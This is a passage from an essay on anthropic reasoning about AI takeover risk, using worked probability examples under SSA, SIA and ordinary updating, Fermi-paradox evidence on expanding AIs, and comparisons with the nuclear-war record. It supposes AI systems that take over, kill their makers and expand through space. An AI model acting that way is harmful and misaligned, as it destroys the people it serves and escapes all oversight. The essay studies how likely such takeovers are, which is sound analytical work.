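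One can work out how much each kind of evidence contributes. Suppose that, on average, ten other civilizations would have reached our stage in places and times from which light could have reached us by now. Suppose also that every takeover produces an expanding AI and that nothing else expands. We would then expect 5 expanding AIs if the risk of a takeover were 50 percent, and 0.1 if it were 1 percent. The chance that there are none is 0.7 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second, which favours the lower risk by a factor of 134. Olson's model divides this factor as follows:

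| Speed of expansion, as a share of light speed | Factor from our galaxy being untouched | Factor from the empty sky, given an untouched galaxy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 134 | 134 |
| 50% | 1.85 | 72.8 | 134 |
| 90% | 35.6 | 3.77 | 134 |
| 99% | 116 | 1.16 | 134 |

The total evidence doesn't depend on how fast AIs expand, just as on Thomas's view it didn't depend on who survived a takeover. If AIs expand slowly, almost all the evidence comes from observing the sky, and people on both sides of the dispute about survival can use it. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, almost all of it comes from our being here. Someone who takes our being here for granted, as defenders of the anthropic shadow do, would then learn almost nothing from the sky about how common takeovers are.

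AIs might also be hard to see even if they expand slowly. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without producing much that telescopes could detect. A commenter on the recent forum post said that the best catalogue of stars in our galaxy covers only about 1 percent of them, and that searches for the waste heat of giant machines have examined only tens of thousands of candidates. These points make the empty sky weaker evidence against expanding AIs. They don't weaken the evidence from our galaxy being untouched, unless quiet machines would also have left planets like ours alone.

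The factor of 134 also assumes that we know roughly how many civilizations there should be, but nobody does. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, start from a range of more than a hundred orders of magnitude for how often civilizations like ours appear. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, we are probably alone even before we count the silence as evidence. The silence then mainly suggests that civilizations are rare, and it favours a 1 percent risk over a 50 percent risk by a factor of only about 1.02.

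But Olson and Ord use SIA, so they favour universes in which many civilizations find themselves in empty space. That can happen only if few of them expand, or if they expand slowly. You therefore divide your initial probability for each possible chance of expansion by that chance, which favours a 1 percent chance over a 50 percent chance by a factor of 50. The effect on speed is even stronger. Someone who initially thought the maximum speed was equally likely to be 10 percent or 90 percent of the speed of light should become 99.9 percent confident in the lower figure. A perfect search of the sky that found nothing would cancel the shift towards lower speeds, but would leave the chance of expansion as low as before. Only an expansion of our own would reverse that. Olson and Ord suggest watching how spacecraft develop, because if very high speeds turn out to be practical, the reasoning or the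 model is probably flawed.

They regard the low chance of expansion as bad news for human survival, since it makes every obstacle common to all civilizations look more dangerous. For AI, the implication depends on what happens after a takeover. An AI that kills its makers and fills the universe has expanded, so the result makes this kind of takeover less likely and the kind Garrett describes more likely.

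Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model in *SIA doomsday: The filter is ahead* (2010). Each of her three possible worlds has three planets, only one of which colonizes space. In two of the worlds, the filter comes before our stage, so one planet reaches our stage. In the third, the filter comes after it, so all three planets do. The worlds start out equally likely, so SIA raises the probability that the filter is ahead from 1 in 3 to 3 in 5. With realistic numbers of planets, a filter ahead would be close to certain. Together with Lewis's argument, this implies that someone who uses SIA should be more worried about the future in general, but less worried about an AI that expands.

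### No observers, or none like us

Vacuum decay and a fast AI takeover would look the same from Earth, because both would arrive with hardly any warning and leave nobody here to record them. But vacuum decay would leave no observers anywhere it went, whereas the AI might create far more minds than the universe had ever contained. If those minds count as observers, Q is close to 1, and most observers would know what had happened. Civilizations that the takeover had not reached would still have no record of it.

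A catastrophe can leave many observers and still be hidden from observers like us. Our inference depends on whether someone in our position could exist and find a trace of it. A takeover on Earth that killed every human would be hidden from humans in the same way, even if the AI remembered it perfectly. Conversely, a slow swarm of unconscious machines that had killed its makers might contain no observers, if observers must be conscious, but other civilizations could watch it dismantle stars for millions of years.

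Observers hidden from us may still matter to someone who reasons under SSA. In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Barta (2023) applies Pereira's argument about AI to the expanding civilizations proposed by Hanson and colleagues. If those civilizations fill the universe, most observers should belong to them, so it is strange that we don't. Barta considers whether the civilizations might expand using robots with nobody living among them, or might themselves be unconscious. Either would remove the puzzle, but would also mean that fast expansion leaves few observers.

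Barta also considers leaving the expanders out of the reference class because we know we are not among them. But we also know that we don't live around a small, long-lived star. If we left out the civilizations around such stars for the same reason, our early arrival would no longer be surprising, and Hanson and colleagues would lose one of their main reasons for thinking that the expanders exist.

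## One record judged under each view

Suppose that 1,000 civilizations of equal size develop AI, and all face the same risk of an AI takeover by a certain date. The risk is either high (90 percent) or low (10 percent), and you initially consider the two equally likely. By that date, your civilization has had no takeover. How likely is it that the risk was high? This example is not from a published paper, and it uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

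If the risk is high, we expect 900 civilizations to have had a takeover and 100 to have escaped. If it is low, we expect 100 takeovers and 900 escapes. Everyone in the dispute accepts these figures.

### Answers from 2 to 50 percent

Under ordinary updating, which Thomas defends, you consider only your own civilization. It had a 10 percent chance of escaping if the risk was high and a 90 percent chance if the risk was low. Multiplying each chance by the starting probability of 50 percent gives 0.05 and 0.45. The first is a tenth of the total, so the probability of high risk falls from 50 percent to 10 percent.

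Under SSA, as *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) explains, the likelihood is instead the share of the reference class that sees what you see. Suppose the class contains only observers alive at the date, and takeovers leave nobody. The class is then the people in 100 civilizations if the risk is high, and the people in 900 if it is low. Everyone in the class sees a clean record in both cases, so the likelihood is 100 percent either way. The probability of high risk therefore stays at 50 percent, which is the anthropic shadow at full strength.

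Suppose that one takeover in ten leaves observers, in the same numbers as before. If the risk is high, 90 civilizations that had a takeover join the 100 that escaped, and 100/190, or 52.6 percent, of the class sees a clean record. If the risk is low, the share is 900/910, or 98.9 percent. The probability of high risk is then 52.6 / (52.6 + 98.9), or 35 percent.

The class could also include AI minds, with each takeover leaving ten for every person alive before it. Or it could include an earlier generation, as large as the present one, that lived in all 1,000 civilizations before any takeover.

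| Who is in the class | Clean share, high risk | Clean share, low risk | Probability of high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers at the date, Q = 0 | 100/100 | 900/900 | 50% |
| Observers at the date, Q = 0.1 | 100/190 | 900/910 | 35% |
| Observers at the date, Q = 0.5 | 100/550 | 900/950 | 16% |
| Observers at the date, Q = 1 | 100/1,000 | 900/1,000 | 10% |
| The same, with ten minds per person after a takeover | 100/9,100 | 900/1,900 | 2% |
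| Q = 0, plus an equal earlier generation | 100/1,100 | 900/1,900 | 16% |

SIA gives a 10 percent probability of high risk in every row. In the row with ten minds per person, SIA first weights each hypothesis by its number of observers, 9,100 for high risk and 1,900 for low, which raises the probability of high risk to 83 percent. But only 1.1 percent of observers see a clean record if the risk is high, compared with 47.4 percent if it is low, which lowers the probability to 10 percent. Multiplying the number of observers by the share who see a clean record always gives 100 for high risk and 900 for low, regardless of who else is in the class.

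If the next period is as dangerous as the last, someone who answered 2 percent should expect about a 12 percent chance of a takeover during it. The chance rises to 18 percent for someone who answered 10 percent, and to 50 percent for someone who answered 50 percent.

The disagreement comes down to four choices:

1. whether your own survival is evidence
2. which observers belong in the class
3. how long a span of time the class covers
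4. whether each mind counts separately

### Whether your own survival is evidence

Someone who stays at 50 percent takes their own survival for granted. Stuart Armstrong, in *Anthropics made easy?*, thinks people are misled by the true statement that if we are having this conversation, humanity survived the Cold War, however dangerous it was. That statement concerns the probability that we survived, given that we are talking. The question is how likely it is that the Cold War was safe, given that we survived. Survival must raise that probability, because a safe war is by definition one we were more likely to survive. Armstrong put the question to seven people at or around an effective altruism conference, and five got it wrong.

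A defender of the shadow can accept this use of Bayes's theorem and still say that survivors are a filtered sample. *How to Select Observers* (2020) distinguishes between being one of the observers and being picked out by something else, and finds that selection effects tend to arise only in the second case.

A commenter on King's post, *Anthropically blind*, gives an example in which a newcomer and a resident draw different conclusions from the same record. Many worlds are under repeated attack, and each summons a hero before every battle. You are summoned to a world that has survived 1,079 attacks. No destroyed world could have summoned you, so you learn little from this world's survival about how dangerous the attacks are. But a resident who lived through all 1,079 has very strong evidence that something protects it.

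An ordinary updater should therefore move towards 50 percent on learning that we are like the hero. The obvious way for us to be like the hero is to have been born after the danger had passed. King concedes that his argument, which is about how an agent would want its future self to reason, technically doesn't cover the Cold War, because it happened before he was born. He replies that it would be very unnatural for the world to have become dangerous only after his birth.

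The best evidence against taking survival for granted comes from cases where a survivor can share information with someone who was never at risk. In another example from the same discussion, you sit for an hour in a box that will kill you when a particular atom decays. The atom has a half-life of one minute, so your chance of surviving is about 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>. If you come out alive, the physicists outside will conclude that the experiment did not work as described. You now have the same facts as they do, so it is hard to see why you should still believe that it did.

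A commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* accepts a similar disagreement between someone in New Zealand and a family that depends on a shop in Washington, a likely target in a nuclear war. The commenter argues that the long peace since 1946 is weaker evidence for the family that nuclear war is unlikely. If the family phoned New Zealand, they should treat what they heard as biased, like results from a drug company that may be hiding bad ones. But the New Zealander isn't hiding anything, and both already know that there has been no war. It would be odd if someone could learn that nuclear war is unlikely by moving from Washington to Wellington. Anyone who agrees with this objection has a good reason to lower their estimate from 50 percent to 10.

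### Which observers belong in the class

Whether a takeover leaves observers makes no difference to an ordinary updater, but it matters a lot to someone who samples only from those alive at the date. Evidence that half of takeovers leave people alive, or leave AI systems able to study their own record, should lower the latter's probability from 50 percent to 16 percent.

The result also depends on the number of civilizations. If takeovers leave nobody and ours is the only civilization, the reference class is empty unless we escaped, so our existence is evidence of low risk even under SSA with the narrowest class. With two civilizations, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 percent if the risk is high and 99 percent if it is low.

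| Number of civilizations | Chance that at least one escapes, high risk | Chance that at least one escapes, low risk | Probability of high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 99% | 16% |
| 10 | 65% | almost 100% | 39% |
| 50 | 99% | almost 100% | 50% |

So a defender of the anthropic shadow should give it up if they come to think we are alone, and evidence of a few dozen other civilizations at our stage would restore the case for it. *Are There Many Worlds?* (2014) argues that our existence is itself evidence of a very large universe, and that observers in such a universe will typically see catastrophes at a lower rate than the baseline.

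But a lower rate than the baseline is misleading only if your own civilization is as dangerous as the rest, so the shadow arises only if the risk is the same everywhere. Suppose half of the 1,000 civilizations have a high risk and half have a low one, and that 50 of the high-risk civilizations and 450 of the low-risk ones escape. A random survivor then has a 10 percent chance of living in a high-risk civilization, even if takeovers leave nobody and the class contains only people alive at the date.

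One of the comments on *Anthropics made easy?* defends ordinary updating with a game show example that overlooks this condition. Six contestants face a challenge that a third of them pass, and another six face one that half of them pass. Two pass the harder challenge and three pass the easier one, so passing is evidence of having faced the easier one. This is correct when both groups exist, as they do in the game show, but a defender of the shadow can reply that only one level of AI risk exists.

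Evidence about where the risk comes from should change people's views here. If AI is hard to control for mathematical reasons, every civilization faces much the same problem. If the danger depends mostly on politics, or on which company happens to be ahead, civilizations will differ, and someone at 50 percent should lower that figure towards 10.

Neal's method, from *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, also depends on the size of the universe. It compares hypotheses by how likely they make it that somebody with exactly your memories exists. With 1,000 civilizations, such a person is about nine times as likely to exist if the risk is low, so the probability that the risk is high is 10 percent. In a vast enough universe, such a person is almost certain to exist either way, and the probability returns to 50 percent. A defender of the method, commenting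 on Armstrong's post, found it strange that the answers to local questions should depend on the size of the universe, and thought any repair should leave the answers for smaller universes unchanged.

### How long a span of time to include

Including one earlier generation lowers the answer from 50 percent to 16, and including ten lowers it to 11. Those generations lived in all 1,000 civilizations, so including more of them brings the class closer to the same size under both hypotheses. The answer then depends mainly on how many people see a clean record, and nine times as many do if the risk is low.

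Including future generations has the opposite effect. Suppose the class contains one earlier generation, the present one and ten later ones, and every civilization that has escaped so far lasts through all of them. Counting each civilization's generation as one member, the class has 2,100 members if the risk is high and 10,900 if it is low. Your own generation makes up 4.8 percent of the class in the first case and 8.3 percent in the second, so the probability of high risk is 37 percent. With a hundred later generations, it is 48 percent. That is close to the shadow's answer, but here the reason is that the Doomsday argument counts against long futures.

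With a wide reference class, the answer therefore depends partly on a forecast of how long a surviving civilization will last. Someone who uses such a class should worry more about AI on learning that civilizations that get past this date can expect to last for millions of years. Most people would find that backwards, which is a reason to adopt SIA, since it cancels the Doomsday argument.

Someone who wants to keep the class narrow might exclude people at other dates because they already know the date. But they also know that they have not had a takeover, so they need a reason not to exclude everyone who has. Excluding those people would give 50 percent even when every takeover leaves billions of witnesses.

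### Whether each mind counts separately

The 2 percent answer depends entirely on how many minds are counted. If each civilization counts once, however many minds it has, a takeover that always leaves observers gives 10 percent. If each mind counts separately, ten AI minds per person gives 2.3 percent, and no number of AI minds can bring the answer below 1.2 percent.

*Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* discusses an example from the physicist Sean Carroll that counts against reasoning as if we were typical observers. In it, one theory implies that a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti has vastly more intelligent lizards than there are humans on Earth, and another does not. Such reasoning would let us rule out the first theory without pointing a telescope at Tau Ceti. Carroll finds this unacceptable, and the paper agrees.

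The same test applies to takeovers. The high-risk hypothesis implies many civilizations full of AI minds, and you are not one of those minds. Anyone who thinks the lizards are still possible should not treat this as a reason for optimism about AI, and should move their estimate from 2 percent back to 10.

For anyone who still counts observers by number, it matters whether successor AI would be one system or a trillion. The design of AI systems after a takeover would then be evidence about how likely the takeover was, which is another reason to doubt the method.

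Adopting SIA avoids the problem but raises that of the presumptuous philosopher. *How to Select Observers* also argues that SIA gives the wrong answer when the theories being compared are mutually exclusive, as the two levels of risk are here. Someone who accepts this objection can't use SIA to justify the 10 percent, but can still reach that figure by ordinary updating.

### Why the two records need separate treatment

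The same calculation applies to nuclear war. Suppose that the chance of an all-out war by now was also either 90 or 10 percent, that this risk is independent of the risk from AI, and that you sample only from observers alive today.

| What each catastrophe leaves | High nuclear risk, given no war | High AI risk, given no takeover |
|---|---|---|
| War leaves nobody, takeovers leave nobody | 50% | 50% |
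| War leaves nobody, takeovers leave observers | 50% | 10% |
| War leaves observers, takeovers leave nobody | 10% | 50% |
| War leaves observers, takeovers leave observers | 10% | 10% |

Each column depends only on how lethal its own catastrophe is. If a defender of the shadow accepts that successor AI would count as an observer, the figure in the right-hand column falls to 10 percent. The left-hand column doesn't change, because no such AI existed during the Cold War. Evidence that people would have survived that war makes the nuclear record more trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether anyone would survive an AI takeover.

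As *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) argues, many people would have survived a nuclear war, so the bias in that record depends on how many people would be alive today if one had happened. The left-hand figure is 16 percent if a war would have left half as many people alive today, and 35 percent if it would have left a tenth as many. Research on nuclear winter and on how quickly populations recover could therefore change how strong the nuclear record is as evidence.

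*Nuclear war anthropics* quotes a 2021 conversation in which the podcast host Julia Galef described the puzzle in that record to the philosopher Toby Ord. She would have given many of the nuclear near misses a 25 percent chance of becoming a war, but with so many of them, it is surprising that none did. Ten such incidents would all end safely only 6 percent of the time. If the chance was 2.5 percent each, they would all end safely 78 percent of the time, so for someone who updates in the ordinary way, the record favors the lower figure by a factor of 14. Someone who thinks that a war would have left nobody alive, and that there are many civilizations like ours, can keep the 25 percent estimate. Ord writes in his book *The Precipice* that selection effects don't seem to have distorted the historical record much, though he notes that only a handful of papers address the question.

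Most of the technologies on an optimist's list were never lethal enough to leave no observers. Before any correction for selection effects, ten technologies without a catastrophe favour a risk of 1 in 100 each over 1 in 10 by a factor of 2.6. Suppose that a catastrophe would have killed everyone for only two of the ten. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow must discard those two but can keep the other eight, which still favour the lower risk by a factor of 2.1.

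The nuclear record is evidence about AI only to the extent that the two risks are related. Suppose you think there is an even chance that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and an even chance that the two risks are unrelated. If the nuclear record lowers the probability of high nuclear risk to 10 percent, the probability of high AI risk falls only from 50 percent to 30. Someone who sees no connection between the two risks should leave it at 50, even if every nuclear war would have left plenty of witnesses.

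AI's own record doesn't have this problem of resemblance. Everyone alive who is old enough to consider the record has lived through at least part of it, so we are more like the resident than the summoned hero. But the example assumed that a high risk would already have produced a takeover nine times in ten, which gave the record far more weight than it has today. Earlier AI systems were too weak to make a takeover that likely. If the chance of a takeover by now was 9 percent under the high-risk hypothesis and 1 percent under the low-risk one, ordinary updating lowers the probability of high risk only from 50 percent to 48. Even the strongest form of the shadow would change that result by only two percentage points.

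Both sides should therefore give more weight to evidence about what past systems could do than to evidence about who would survive. If AI systems turned out to have been capable for years of taking over, making the two chances 45 percent and 5 percent, the same clean record would lower the probability of high risk to 37 percent.
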